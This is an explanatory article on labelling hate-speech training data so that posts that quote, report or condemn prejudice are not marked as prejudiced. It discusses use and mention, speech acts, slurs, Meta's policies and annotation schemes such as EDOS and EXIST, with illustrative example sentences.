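# Labelling harmful-speech data: telling posts that express prejudice from posts that report or condemn it

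## Why posts about prejudice get labelled as prejudice

Social media platforms receive far more posts than people could read, so they use classifiers, programs that sort posts into categories, to find hate speech and other abuse. To create the training data, annotators read thousands of posts and label each one, for example as "hateful" or "not hateful". Training then adjusts the classifier until its output matches those labels as closely as possible. Many datasets give the same label to posts that express prejudice and posts that quote, describe, discuss or condemn it. A classifier trained on such data will tend to flag them all, and the people who quote an insult are often the people it was aimed at.

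Take a fairly mild example, the sentence "Immigrants are lazy", and put it in five posts.

| Post | Label it should get |
|---|---|
| "Immigrants are lazy." | Direct harmful speech |
| "'Immigrants are lazy' is a lie and I'm tired of reading it." | Counterspeech |
| "My manager told me today that immigrants are lazy. I came here in 2009 and I've never missed a shift." | Reported speech |
| "Councillor tells housing meeting that immigrants are lazy; two members walk out." | Reported speech |
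| "Where does the idea that immigrants are lazy come from? Newspapers? Parents?" | Discussion of prejudice |

Direct harmful speech expresses the author's own prejudice, abuse or threat. Counterspeech challenges or condemns harmful speech. Reported speech relates what someone else said or did, whether the author was the target or is passing on news. Discussion of prejudice treats it as a topic without expressing or condemning it. Only direct harmful speech belongs under a label that leads to removal. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit of how language models moderate reclaimed slurs (slurs that members of the targeted group use without hostility), draws similar distinctions. It sorts posts into eight contexts, including counterspeech, quotation, discussion of a slur, and recollection of a time when someone used one.

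All five posts contain the phrase "immigrants are lazy". The simplest trained classifiers give every word or short phrase a weight and add up the weights. If this phrase appears mostly in posts labelled hateful, it gets a large weight, and all five posts start from the same high score. Something else in the post has to lower that score. The word "lie" might do this for the counterspeech. The manager post has less to lower its score, because the words in "my manager told me today that" occur in every sort of post and so carry little weight either way.

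A list of forbidden words cannot separate posts that express prejudice from posts that report or condemn it. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (Yadav and Bhardwaj, 2026) illustrates this with a contrast pair, two posts that share most of their words but need opposite labels. The pair is in Hinglish, a mixture of English and Hindi in Roman letters, and translates as "She was called X" and "Calling a woman X is wrong", with the same slur for X. A list that contains the slur flags both posts. Trained classifiers do better, though the best of the simple ones in the paper's test still got about one such pair in five wrong, while a frontier language model got every pair right. The pair also shows how hard it can be to draw the line between expressing prejudice and reporting it. "She was called X" relates what somebody else said, so it is reported speech by the definitions above, but Yadav and Bhardwaj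 label it misogynistic.

### Use and mention

Philosophers of language distinguish between using words and mentioning them. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas" to talk about fruit. "'Bananas' has 7 letters" mentions the word to talk about the word itself. Both examples come from *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), which takes its definition from 2010 work by the computational linguist Shomir Wilson. Under this definition, a sentence mentions a word or set of words if those words refer to one of their own properties, such as spelling, pronunciation or meaning. In a quotation, the property may be the original source, as Wilson explains in *The Creation of a Corpus of English Metalanguage* (2012). For harmful speech, the source matters most. The manager post and the councillor post both present the sentence as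 something a particular person said.

Wilson tried to train annotators with an abstract definition like this one and failed, so he gave them a substitution test. They replaced the words in question with a phrase such as "that word" or "that sentence", and if the meaning survived, the words were a mention. "That sentence is a lie" means the same as the opening of the counterspeech post. The same substitution in the first post removes its claim about immigrants. The test fits the post about where the idea comes from less neatly, because "that idea" refers to a belief rather than to particular wording.

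A mention can still be hostile. "My grandfather always said immigrants are lazy, and he was right" passes the substitution test but still expresses prejudice. The definition of mention doesn't settle whether someone who reports words also endorses them, because that depends on the speech act, meaning what the person does in saying them. *xList-Hate* (2026), which breaks hate speech detection into a checklist of questions, therefore includes a separate question on whether the speaker appears to advocate the hateful message or to use it critically or descriptively.

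Quotation marks are an unreliable guide to whose words a post contains, because people use them inconsistently. In informal posts, many writers type quickly, paraphrase, or leave readers to work out who said what. Wilson decided against collecting examples from discussion boards because, without consistent marks, finding candidates would have taken too long. He used Wikipedia instead, but writers there also use quotation marks, italics and bold type for other purposes. Of the 2,393 highlighted phrases he collected that stood just after a word associated with mention, such as "call" or "term", only 629 were mentions. A rule that exempts anything in quotation marks would therefore miss many real quotations and exempt many phrases that aren't quotations.

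Replies also repeat wording from the statements they answer. Gligorić and colleagues studied 1,826 pairs of harmful statements and replies countering them, and found that the longest string of words shared by a pair averaged 3.44 words. In one pair, the statement calls feminism "a divisive force in society", and the reply describes how people come to believe that "feminism is a divisive force for society". The average is a rough measure of how much replies repeat claims, since a shared string can be a stock phrase as easily as a claim, and the pairs include replies to vaccine misinformation as well as to hate. But the researchers also checked by hand that the statement used the shared words and the reply mentioned them.

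### From label to removal

Suppose an annotator is given the manager post. The annotation scheme, which is the set of labels with their definitions and rules, may contain only one question. Gligorić and colleagues give a typical one: "Does the above text contain rude, hateful, aggressive, disrespectful, or unreasonable language?" The post does contain hateful language, so an annotator who answers yes has followed the instructions. The dataset now has a first-hand account of discrimination labelled as hateful, and training will raise the classifier's score for similar accounts.

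A definition of hate speech could prevent this mislabelling, but *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of 135 hate speech datasets, found that 23 of them (17%) report none. Of the definitions the others report, 36% refer to intent, such as intent to insult or incite violence. A definition that doesn't mention intent can still explicitly exclude quotations, but annotators given neither criterion must guess whether a quotation counts as hate speech.

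Platforms then use the classifier's output to decide what to do with a post. Meta, which runs Facebook and Instagram, describes its process in *How enforcement technology works* (2022). One model predicts whether a post is hate speech, and a separate system decides whether to delete the post, demote it (show it to fewer people) or send it to human reviewers. When reviewers make the final decision, the technology learns from it too, so a reviewer who takes down the manager post also adds a training label. According to Meta's *How technology detects violations*, the company removes millions of posts and accounts a day, most of them automatically, without human review.

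Meta now enforces more of its rules with large language models, but its moderation still depends on human labels. 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that these models have taken over about half of human review requests in 2026. Appeals still usually go to people. RedUSERS's *Meta quiere moderar el 90% del contenido de sus redes con IA* (2026) adds that the company has replaced Google's Gemini with its own model, trained on human moderators' decisions. The new model can therefore repeat old judgements about quoted insults, even if the moderators who made them have left.

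Meta tests these systems before they go live by comparing their decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, as it describes in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026). In November 2026, staff complained to the Guardian that the systems miss nuance and take down posts that should stay up. Meta replied that the systems make 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. Experienced reviewers may well handle quotation better than crowd workers with a one-line question. But to count mistakes, testers need a set of decisions they treat as correct, and if that set marks a quoted insult as a violation, removing the manager post counts as a correct decision.

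### Wrong labels and wrong predictions

The manager post can be taken down for two reasons. Posts like it may have been labelled harmless in the training data, but the classifier gave too much weight to three words. Improving the model or adding more examples can correct that wrong prediction. Or such posts may have been labelled hateful in the training data, and the classifier reproduced what it learned. A better model won't fix that, and may make it worse by matching the bad labels more closely.

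Van Aken, Risch and colleagues (2018) found both faults in an early study, *Challenges for Toxic Comment Classification*. They trained a combination of classifiers on 223,549 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles, and on 24,783 tweets. They then read 200 wrongly flagged and 200 wrongly passed comments from Wikipedia, and all 113 such errors in the hate class on Twitter.

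One study of harmless comments that classifiers had wrongly flagged put 17% of the Wikipedia sample and 8% of the Twitter sample in a category called "quotations or references", for comments that refer to other people's toxic language. In the study's example, an editor mentions having deleted a comment that called Jews dumb, and repeats the deleted words without quotation marks. A larger group of false alarms, 60% on Wikipedia, contained swear words, for instance in an apology where the author swears at himself.

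Van Aken and colleagues also examined comments that were labelled toxic but that the classifiers had passed as harmless. In the Wikipedia data, they thought 23% of these labels were wrong under the dataset's own definition of toxicity, and one common pattern was a comment that merely cited toxic content. One such comment tells editors that there is never a reason to call a colleague "an idiot". The classifiers rightly passed it, but this counted as an error. The 23% reflects the researchers' own judgement, and not all of those comments are quotations. Of the false alarms on Wikipedia, 53% looked toxic to them despite a harmless label.

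These shares probably understate the problem with quotation. Van Aken and colleagues read only comments where the classifier and the label disagreed. If a comment containing a quotation was labelled toxic and the classifier also flagged it, the comment was not in their sample.

### Measuring errors and agreement

Research on these errors often uses the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless posts of a given kind that a classifier marks as harmful. The rate can depend heavily on which kind of post is counted. For example, a classifier might flag 15 of 20 harmless posts that quote a hateful sentence and 10 of 980 other harmless posts. Its false positive rate over all 1,000 posts would be 2.5%, which looks acceptable, but its rate on the posts that quote would be 75%. Mentions, such as these quotations, are rarer than uses, as Gligorić and colleagues point out, so researchers who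 look only at overall performance can easily miss a failure of this size.

The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of harmful posts that the classifier flags. If the same classifier flags 160 of 200 posts of direct harmful speech, the rate is 80%. A platform can lower its false positive rate by requiring a higher score to flag a post, but some harmful posts will then get through, so neither rate is very informative without the other.

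Both rates depend on the labels. If annotators had labelled the 20 quoting posts as harmful, the false positive rate would be 10 in 980, about 1%, and the true positive rate would be 175 in 220, still about 80%. The classifier would appear to have improved, although it would flag exactly the same posts.

Kappa measures how well annotators agree with one another, after a correction for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

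kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at chance level. Suppose two annotators label 100 posts. They both call 20 harmful and 60 harmless, and they disagree on the other 20, with each annotator calling ten of those harmful. Observed agreement is 0.80. Each annotator has labelled 30% of the posts harmful and 70% harmless, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52.

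A low kappa suggests that annotators read the scheme differently, but a high kappa is only weak evidence that their labels are correct, because kappa measures consistency. If two annotators both literally interpret the question about what a text contains, they will both wrongly label the manager post as hateful, and their agreement will raise the kappa.

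## Deciding what counts as expressing prejudice

An annotator might have to decide whether someone who posts "My manager told me today that immigrants are lazy" is expressing prejudice. A dataset can use at least five tests for this: the wording alone, the author's intention, the likely effect on readers, the author's commitment to the content, or a platform's written rule. The tests mostly produce the same label for plain insults but different labels for quotations.

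### Five tests

The wording test requires the least knowledge. Annotators look for slurs, insults and hostile generalisations without working out whose words they are reading. This makes the test quick, and annotators will probably agree with one another. But it marks every quoted insult as harmful and misses prejudice expressed without hostile words. *He said “who’s gonna take care of your children when you are at ACL?”* (Chiril, Moriceau and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of a sexist sentence in which every word is harmless: "The goalkeeper has no merit in stopping this pregnant woman shooting".

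Under an intention test, annotators ask what the author was trying to do, such as insult someone, incite violence or warn others. People judge blame this way in ordinary life, and many dataset definitions mention intent. But annotators usually see one short text from a stranger, so they have to guess the intention. People can also express prejudice without a hostile purpose. "Many women have a quality of purity that few men have" is an example of what psychologists call benevolent sexism, which takes the form of a compliment. An annotator looking for an intent to insult would not label it as prejudice.

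An effect test asks annotators to predict what a post will do to its readers. Harm to readers is a large part of why platforms moderate, but the prediction depends on who those readers are. The manager post may well upset immigrants who have heard the same thing at work, so this test can lead annotators to label a victim's account as prejudiced simply because it is upsetting. In a private group whose members all dislike immigrants, "Immigrants are lazy" offends nobody. It may harden the members' views, but an annotator can't observe that. *No Harm, Still Foul*, a philosophical article on the ethics of slurs, argues that slurring people is wrong whatever effects it has. If that is right, even a perfect prediction of effects would miss some of what is wrong with a post.

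Annotators using a commitment test ask whether the author stands behind the content. Someone who writes "Dan says it's raining" vouches only that Dan said so, not that it is raining. Commitment is more public than intention, because readers can hold an author to even an insincere claim. For example, a person who posts "Immigrants are lazy" just to annoy a friend has still made that claim.

Annotators applying this test need to know whose words the post contains and what the author thinks of them. Sarcasm makes that difficult, as does speech that asserts nothing. "Go back where you came from" is a command, which can't be true or false, and "Why are immigrants so lazy?" is a question that presupposes they are lazy. Gligorić and colleagues point out that harmful language often comes as questions and hints that need not express a committed belief. The test therefore has to cover attitudes and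 threats as well as claims, so that annotators ask whether the contempt in the post is the author's own. This wider test matches the definition of direct harmful speech.

The last option is to label posts by a platform's written rule. Annotators need the current text and preferably the company's internal guidance. The labels will fit the decisions that the classifier has to support, but they go out of date when the company edits the rule, and the rule may not match prejudice very closely. For example, Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy, as it stood in November 2026, protects immigrants only from the most severe attacks, such as comparisons to insects or claims that they are violent criminals. Laziness isn't on that list, so "Immigrants are lazy" appears to be allowed on Facebook even when it is the poster's own opinion. "Mexicans are lazy" would probably count as a banned insult, because the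 policy protects national origin more fully.

### The speech-act argument

Chiril and colleagues, who labelled French tweets about sexism, argue in detail for treating reports of sexism differently from sexist posts. They conclude in their paper's subtitle that "Reported Sexist Acts are Not Sexist".

One approach starts from the philosopher J. L. Austin's work on speech acts, the things people do by speaking. "Paul is cleaning up his room" asserts something, "Is Paul cleaning up his room?" asks about it, and "Paul, clean up your room!" orders it. The three sentences share the same content but differ in force, which is what the speaker does with that content. So an annotator who has found sexist content in a tweet doesn't yet know whether the author is expressing, reporting or condemning it.

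Chiril and colleagues then sort assertions by how directly they address someone. In a direct assertion, the speaker addresses the target in the second person, as in "You're a woman I'll never agree with you about football". The speaker calls on the woman to accept the claim, and Chiril and colleagues think this makes it an insult and gives it the greatest impact. In a descriptive assertion, the speaker talks about women in the third person. For example, one Twitter user argued that women love cleaning, so Anne Hidalgo, then the mayor of Paris, should clean the streets herself. The speaker asks nobody in particular to respond, and the impact may be lower.

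In a reported assertion, the author describes or denounces someone else's sexism. One woman writes that her boss asked, "who's going to cook for your husband when you're away?" She doesn't vouch for the assumption behind his question, just as a person who says "I heard that you were coming too" doesn't vouch for the rumour. Chiril and colleagues add that a sense of disapproval "may emerge" from such a report.

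They conclude that direct, descriptive and reporting assertions all have sexist content, but that only the direct and descriptive ones are really sexist. A woman who reads one of those can be its target, while a woman who reads a report is a witness. Platforms may therefore moderate direct and descriptive assertions but should leave reports alone.

Most of this argument is about how much commitment a post requires from its readers, which varies by degree. The Hidalgo tweet already requires less than the football tweet, so this difference in degree can't explain why the line should fall between description and report. The speaker's commitment explains it much better. The person who wrote the Hidalgo tweet endorses the claim about women as fully as the person who wrote the football tweet does, while the woman quoting her boss doesn't endorse his. The argument also needs an unstated premise,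 that a post is sexist only if its author endorses the sexism in it. That seems right for claims like "immigrants are lazy" but is more doubtful for slurs.

The paper's examples include reports of acts. In one, a woman dozes on the metro and wakes to find the hand of the man beside her on her leg. Chiril and colleagues call reports second-hand information, but this one is first-hand. She isn't quoting anyone, and she vouches for the truth of what she writes, but she doesn't endorse the man's behaviour. Annotators should therefore ask whether the author endorses the prejudice in the post, not whether the author believes the sentence.

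### Three difficult posts

A post can report prejudice with approval, as in "My manager told the new guy that immigrants are lazy. About time somebody did." This post contains a reporting verb, one of the clues Chiril and colleagues list for reports, and could easily contain the others, such as quotation marks or a location. But the second sentence shows that the author shares the manager's opinion. Disapproval only "may emerge" from a report, and this one expresses approval instead. The argument still holds if annotators judge the author's commitment over the whole post, but not if they decide from grammar alone that it is a report.

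A quotation with no comment is harder to label, such as "'Immigrants are lazy.' Councillor at Tuesday's housing meeting." The author asserts only that the councillor said it. The author might be a journalist, an opponent who thinks the remark is obviously wrong, or a supporter who agrees with it. By the speech-act argument, none of the three is expressing prejudice. That is correct about what the post asserts, but the supporter may still be expressing prejudice by sharing the quotation. An annotator who has only the text can't tell the supporter from the journalist, so the scheme needs a default label for such posts, or the annotator needs more context.

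A denial such as "It's not racist to say immigrants are lazy" is literally a claim about what counts as racist. The author could add "but it's false" without contradiction. Most readers will still assume that the author thinks immigrants are lazy, because people seldom defend saying things they believe to be untrue. Annotators who count only literal commitments will label the post harmless, while those who also count implied ones will label it direct harmful speech. Counting implied commitments seems better, since otherwise anyone could make any insult acceptable by putting "It's not racist to say" in front of it. The drawback is that annotators will sometimes draw different inferences from the same post.

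The other tests give different results for these posts.

| Test | Report told with approval | Quotation with no comment | "It's not racist to say…" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Harmful | Harmless | Harmful if implied commitments count |
| Intention | Harmful | Unknown | Probably harmful |
| Wording | Harmful | Harmful | Harmful |
| Likely effect | Harmful | Depends on who reads it | Probably harmful |

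Only the wording test gives a firm answer every time, and it gives the same answer for the original manager post.

### Slurs

"Immigrants are lazy" is harmful mostly because of what it claims, so rejecting the claim removes much of the harm. A slur, however, may hurt people even in a sentence that rejects it. If so, a victim who quotes a slur to report it could also hurt readers, and the people building a dataset have to decide whether to label that post harmful.

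Luvell Anderson and Ernie Lepore argued in 2013 that slurs offend because they are prohibited words, a view called prohibitionism. On this view, anyone who writes a slur, even in quotation marks, breaks the prohibition and offends the people who care about it. Most theories at the time held that slurs offend because of what they mean. Anderson and Lepore objected that a quoted slur often still offends, even though quoting a word normally stops it from expressing its meaning.

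Similar concerns led some critics to object to mentioning a slur at all. *Unmasking Slurs*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, quotes their complaint that Geoffrey Nunberg had kept mentioning one in an earlier post while acknowledging that it can hurt. They thought members of oppressed groups were owed more respect and courtesy. The post identifies their position as a version of what Anderson and Lepore call silentism, but it spells out the slur itself.

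Hornsby (2001), in *Meaning and uselessness*, is more relaxed about mention. Hornsby argues that derogatory words are useless to anyone who rejects the contempt they convey, but that some occurrences of them are "utterly inoffensive". The examples are denials in which a speaker rejects a slur, S, by saying that someone is not an S. Hornsby treats these as mentions and relies on the idea that quotation has "some sealing off effect". However, a footnote concedes that quotation is also a sort of use, which explains why a quoted slur can still cause affront.

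The law professors Randall Kennedy and Eugene Volokh come closer to that claim, at least about blame. Their *Quoting Epithets in the Classroom and Beyond* (2020) defends professors who quoted slurs from court cases and historical documents. A post on Volokh's blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, gives two reasons from legal practice. Lawyers and judges have long distinguished between using a word as an insult and mentioning it as a fact in a case, and they strongly prefer accurate quotation to a cleaned-up version.

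These positions conflict less than they seem to, because whether a quoted slur hurts anyone and whether the person quoting it did wrong are separate questions. Lepore now keeps them apart. In *The Evolving Understanding of Slurs*, Stojnić and Lepore (2025) maintain that a slur still stings when quoted, but that mentioning one is not always wrong. They also reject prohibitionism. Their main evidence is that people take offence even when nobody has produced a slur. In one case, an instructor explained that Mandarin speakers often use their word for "that" as a filler, then said the word, which sounds like an English slur. Students were outraged, although the instructor had told them beforehand which word was coming. A ban on the slur can't explain offence at a different word, so Stojnić and Lepore locate the sting in the slur's sound and spelling, which carry associations built up over history.

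Antony (2025), in *A Defense of Lexical Accounts of Slurs*, replies that a sound or spelling offends because people recognise it as a form of a particular word. The dispute is still open, but experiments have narrowed it. Cepollaro, Sulpizio and Bianchi (2019), in *How bad is it to report a slur?*, found that indirect reports, of the form "Y said that X is a P", made slurs and other insults less offensive, but still offensive. They count this against prohibitionism, which does not easily explain why a report should offend less than an attack if both break the same ban.

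*Slurs in quarantine*, a later experiment by Cepollaro, Sulpizio and colleagues (2024), compared Italian slurs and other insults in a plain statement and in three kinds of report. Direct speech put the whole statement in quotation marks, mixed quotation put only the slur or insult in them, and indirect speech used none. Every kind of report lowered the perceived offensiveness, but none removed it. For slurs, though not for other insults, indirect speech was more offensive than direct speech. The researchers hypothesise that speakers use quotation marks to show that they dissociate themselves from the slur. People often leave these marks out of online posts, so a victim who reports a slur in a hurry may cause more offence than one who punctuates carefully, even if both are equally opposed to the word.

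It is best to label the presence of a slur separately from the author's stance towards it. A quoted slur might be a good reason to put a warning over a post, but it is weak evidence that the author is prejudiced. Stojnić and Lepore, who use the Harry Potter insult "mudblood" in place of real slurs, note that writers can make a slur sting less by masking its spelling, as in "mudbl\*\*d". But people also disguise slurs to get past filters, and a disguised slur aimed at somebody is still direct harmful speech, even if it stings less.

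### Quotation as a cover for hate

One objection is that people who want to spread prejudice will learn to do it by quoting. Hornsby cites the British politician Eric Heffer, who once declared "I'm not calling them saboteurs, but that is what they are". Mentioning a word without using it can also be an attack. Someone who follows a wizard with non-magical parents down a corridor, repeating "'Mudblood' has eight letters", is harassing him while stating a fact about spelling. Online, an account could post one racist quotation after another without comment, for followers who enjoy them.

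Quotation alone should never have exempted the first two cases. Heffer endorses the accusation in the second half of the sentence. The person in the corridor shows contempt by choosing whom to follow and what to repeat. A scheme that exempts posts because the author doesn't share the prejudice, rather than because they contain quotation marks, would exempt neither case. The same rule covers any other disguised prejudice, as long as the post or its setting contains evidence of it.

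A better definition won't help an annotator judge an account that posts only quotations, because each post, seen alone, might look exactly like a journalist's. The account's other posts, or the replies, might help. This is a good reason to treat uncommented quotations as uncertain until somebody has checked the context.

Some people use quotation as a cover for expressing prejudice, but that is only a weak reason to label all reports as hate. Those people can switch to coded language, whereas someone describing what a manager said often has no good substitute for the words. Writing "My manager said something prejudiced" is less likely to be labelled as hate, but readers then have to take the author's word for it. The author can mask a few letters of a slur and keep most of the evidence, but a claim like "Immigrants are lazy" contains no slur to mask.

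### What platform rules allow

Platforms also have to decide what to do when they can't tell why someone is quoting. Meta's current policy allows people to repeat a slur, or another person's words, to condemn or report on them "where the speaker's intention is clear". Meta may remove the post if the intention is unclear.

Earlier versions of the policy were more explicit about who had to make the intention clear. In one early version, preserved in the policy's change log, people who shared hate speech to raise awareness or educate others were expected "to clearly indicate their intent". A later version required this. The current wording doesn't name anyone, which seems to let a reviewer infer the intention from context. The author still bears most of the risk, because the post may be removed if the reviewer misses the intention.

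The permitted purposes, condemning and reporting, cover counterspeech and reported speech, but not a question such as "Where does the idea that immigrants are lazy come from?" The older wording about educating others fitted that question better. Meta may read its exception more broadly than the text suggests. In *Slurs in Positive Context*, Meta explains that it also allows slurs used to highlight historical realities and foster understanding. The explanation concerns five posts from 2025 that Meta wrongly removed, then restored after the Oversight Board, which reviews its moderation decisions, raised them.

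Meta has a separate exception for satire, which is stricter about attribution. The author must satirise the offending material or attribute it to someone else "in order to mock or criticize" it, so naming the source of a quotation is not enough.

TikTok's 2023 principles, quoted by Gligorić and colleagues, took a different approach. They banned harassment, including in retaliation, but exempted "non-harassing counter speech". Under that wording, a reply qualifies because of how it treats people, and its author doesn't have to state a purpose. But the exemption covers only counterspeech, so it doesn't explicitly protect the manager post or a news report. Facebook gave authors more responsibility. Its guidelines for publishers from the same year advised them on how to write counterspeech so that Facebook wouldn't mistake it for hate speech.

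Under Meta's current rule, the company "may" remove a post when the intention behind it is unclear, so removing it and leaving it up both comply. Two annotators labelling data by this rule could therefore give opposite labels to the same quotation posted without comment, without either misreading the rule. The dataset's designers have to add their own rule for such posts.

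## Choosing the set of labels

Once a team has decided what counts as expressing prejudice, it has to choose the labels that annotators will use. The simplest choice is a yes/no label with a list of exclusions. A team can also give reports and counterspeech their own classes, ask a second question about the author's intention, or rate posts on a graded scale. Much of the work that explicitly deals with reports of prejudice is about sexism, so most of the schemes below are too.

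### A yes/no label with exclusions

In *SemEval-2023 Task 10*, Kirk, Yin and colleagues (2023) describe an online sexism detection competition and its dataset, EDOS (Explainable Detection of Online Sexism). EDOS contains 20,000 comments, half from Reddit and half from Gab, a social network with many far-right users. They define sexist content as any abuse, explicit or implicit, "directed towards women based on their gender". The annotators found it in 4,854 comments, or 24%.

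*Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes* (Jiang, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the annotators' instructions, which define a comment as sexist if it refers to women or to supporters of feminism and expresses negative sentiment against them on the basis of gender. The instructions then list four kinds of comment that annotators might mistake for sexism: vulgar language that isn't aimed at women, insults to individuals that have nothing to do with gender, abuse of other groups, and criticism of feminism as a theory.

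Reports and counterspeech aren't on the list. An annotator can still work out that a woman who repeats her manager's insult isn't expressing negative sentiment against women. Kirk and colleagues evidently wanted counterspeech labelled as not sexist, since they named it as a common pattern among the harmless comments that all ten of the best systems wrongly flagged as sexist. But annotators should not have to infer such an important exclusion.

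Under the instructions, annotators should by default take a quotation posted without comment "at face value". This seems to mean labelling it as if the poster had said it. It is less clear how to label "'Women are lazy.' Councillor at Tuesday's housing meeting", because naming the speaker might or might not count as a comment.

The EDOS subcategory "prejudiced discussion" also has a misleading name. It covers comments that deny discrimination or justify mistreating women, which are direct harmful speech. Harmless discussion of prejudice is labelled "not sexist".

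Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2021) set a more explicit exclusion in *SWSR*, a Chinese dataset of comments from the microblogging site Sina Weibo. Annotators mark a comment as sexist if it fits any of six descriptions, such as insulting a gender group or expressing bias sarcastically. They mark everything else as non-sexist, including "neutral descriptions or testimonies" of events. They marked 3,093 of the 8,969 comments (34.5%) as sexist.

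That exclusion covers a victim's calm comments more reliably than angry ones. One of the six descriptions covers comments that abuse people who attack a gender group or have negative attitudes towards it. "Anyone who thinks women are lazy is an idiot" is counterspeech, but it also abuses people with a negative attitude towards women, so it appears to count as sexist under SWSR's rules. Under EDOS's rules it is not sexist, because the insult has nothing to do with gender. This difference could affect many comments, since Jiang and colleagues observe that women in their data were more likely to insult men who had made malicious remarks.

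A yes/no label also doesn't record why annotators chose it. In *Incorrect Labels*, a post on the competition's forum, the participant thalari (2022) asked about a comment labelled "not sexist" that expressed surprise that some unnamed people hadn't raped any women. The organisers replied that they couldn't say why the annotators had chosen that label, but suggested that the comment might be sarcastic or might express prejudice against another group. EDOS annotators could mark abuse of other groups, and a majority did so for 2,098 of the 15,146 non-sexist comments. A similar mark for reports and counterspeech would have made EDOS much more useful for studying false positives.

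### Separate classes for reports and counterspeech

In *Beyond Binary Classification*, De Grazia, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2026) applied such labels to 828 Spanish-language videos from TikTok, BitChute and YouTube. Their annotators first decide whether a video is sexist. If it isn't, they can label it as counter-speech, which "opposes, rejects, and critiques sexist behavior", or as reported sexism, which recounts sexist situations in the first or third person. In one example of the latter, a woman recalls how a man isolated her until she had lost her athletics team and her friends. A third label covers non-sexist videos that do neither.

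The Contextual Abuse Dataset, which Bertie Vidgen and colleagues built from Reddit posts and published in 2021, also has a class for counterspeech. Its other classes cover several kinds of abuse, slurs used without hatred, and neutral posts. It has no class for reports, so the manager post would be labelled neutral. The French sexism corpus of Chiril and colleagues does have a class for reports, and a dataset on prejudice against East Asians has one for discussion.

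Finer labels are harder to apply consistently. De Grazia and colleagues split their annotators into two teams and calculated kappa for each. The table gives each team's figures for annotators who had watched the full videos. The sexist/non-sexist figures for TikTok and BitChute come from an earlier round of labelling.

| Label | TikTok and BitChute | YouTube |
|---|---|---|
| Sexist or non-sexist | 0.83, 0.85 | 0.81, 0.67 |
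| Counter-speech | 0.55, 0.54 | 0.38, 0.39 |
| Reported sexism | 0.46, 0.28 | 0.09, 0.34 |

Agreement was lower on YouTube, where both labels were less common. Their rarity may explain part of the drop, because a few disagreements can greatly reduce kappa when few items carry a label. Reporting sexism is also hard to distinguish from condemning it, since people who report it often object to it too.

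These disagreements need not affect moderation. If one annotator calls a video counter-speech and another calls it reported sexism, they still agree that it isn't sexist. The video scheme puts its less reliable distinctions under a fairly reliable one, so a team can train on the top label even if the labels below it are noisy.

### A question about the author's intention

EXIST is a series of competitions on detecting sexism in social networks. *Overview of EXIST 2023* (Plaza, Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues, 2023) describes the 2023 edition, in which six crowd workers labelled each English or Spanish tweet. They first answered a yes/no question, with instructions to answer yes if the tweet "is sexist itself, describes a sexist situation or criticizes a sexist behaviour".

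EXIST's organisers have counted reports and criticism of sexism as positives in the yes/no label from the start. ODESIA's *Sexism identification*, a page on a portal for language-technology tasks, gives the same definition for 2021. For 2022, ODESIA again includes reports, but then defines the "sexist" label as posts that express sexist behaviour or discourse. Someone who read only the label definition could easily conclude that reports count as non-sexist.

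Workers who answered yes then chose one of three intentions.

- **Direct:** the author meant to write a message that is sexist in itself. In the paper's example, someone argues that women should be influencers instead of coding.
- **Reported:** the author meant to share a sexist situation that a woman or women had suffered. In the example, a teacher writes that a young pupil couldn't believe he had lost a race to a girl.
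- **Judgemental:** the author described sexism in order to condemn it. In the example, someone complains that women still earn 25% less than men.

Plaza and colleagues wanted to separate sexism that takes place online from sexism that women suffer elsewhere and report online. Their first labelling task finds tweets about sexism, and the second finds the sexist ones among them. This works well for someone who also wants to study posts in which victims describe sexism. But a moderation team that trains a classifier on labels from the first task alone will teach it to flag those posts. The 2026 edition of *EXIST*, which uses memes and videos, still has both tasks, according to its CLEF page.

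These three labels fit benevolent sexism badly. Only "direct" fits Plaza and colleagues' example "Women must be loved and respected, always treat them like a fragile glass", though its writer probably didn't mean to be sexist. Asking whose view the post expresses would avoid this problem.

Kirk and colleagues decided not to sort sexism by motive in EDOS, because intent is hard to judge without context, but they still told annotators to consider the intention behind a joke. Annotators will need some idea of what a post's author is doing even if a scheme has no separate label for intention.

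### A graded scale

Measuring Hate Speech, a dataset from the University of California, Berkeley, gives each comment a continuous score. One of its creators explains the score in *hatespeech 3-class column*, a discussion on the dataset-hosting site Hugging Face. Annotators answer ten questions about each comment, ranging from its sentiment to whether it is hate speech. A statistical model combines their answers into the score, adjusting for how severe each annotator tends to be.

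The user who started the discussion had looked only at the hate speech question, where 0 means no, 1 means unclear and 2 means yes. "White people are trash" and "that kenyan girl is gorgeous" were both in class 0, but their continuous scores are 0.46 and −4.28. The creator places the first in the range for mild hate speech and the second in the range for supportive speech.

A platform must choose a cut-off score to decide whether to keep or remove a post. "White people are trash" counts as hateful with a cut-off of 0.4 but not with 0.5. The scale does let each platform choose how strict to be, which is useful because direct harmful speech ranges from mild insults to calls for violence.

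A scale is less useful for separating quotation from direct harmful speech. A mild insult from the author and a severe insult that the author quotes and rejects could both get a middling score, and no cut-off would then separate them. A team could use a scale to rate severity, but it would still need a separate label for whose view the post expresses.

### The five posts under each scheme

The table below applies the written rules to the five posts from the opening section. It applies the schemes that cover only sexism as if the posts said "women" instead of "immigrants". The positions in the last column are guesses, because annotators' answers determine the score.

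| Post | EDOS | SWSR | EXIST | Video scheme | Measuring Hate Speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Immigrants are lazy." | Sexist | Sexist | Yes, direct | Sexist | Highest of the five |
| "'Immigrants are lazy' is a lie…" | Not sexist | Non-sexist | Yes, judgemental | Non-sexist, counter-speech | Probably lowest |
| "My manager told me today…" | Not sexist | Non-sexist | Yes, reported | Non-sexist, reported sexism | In between |
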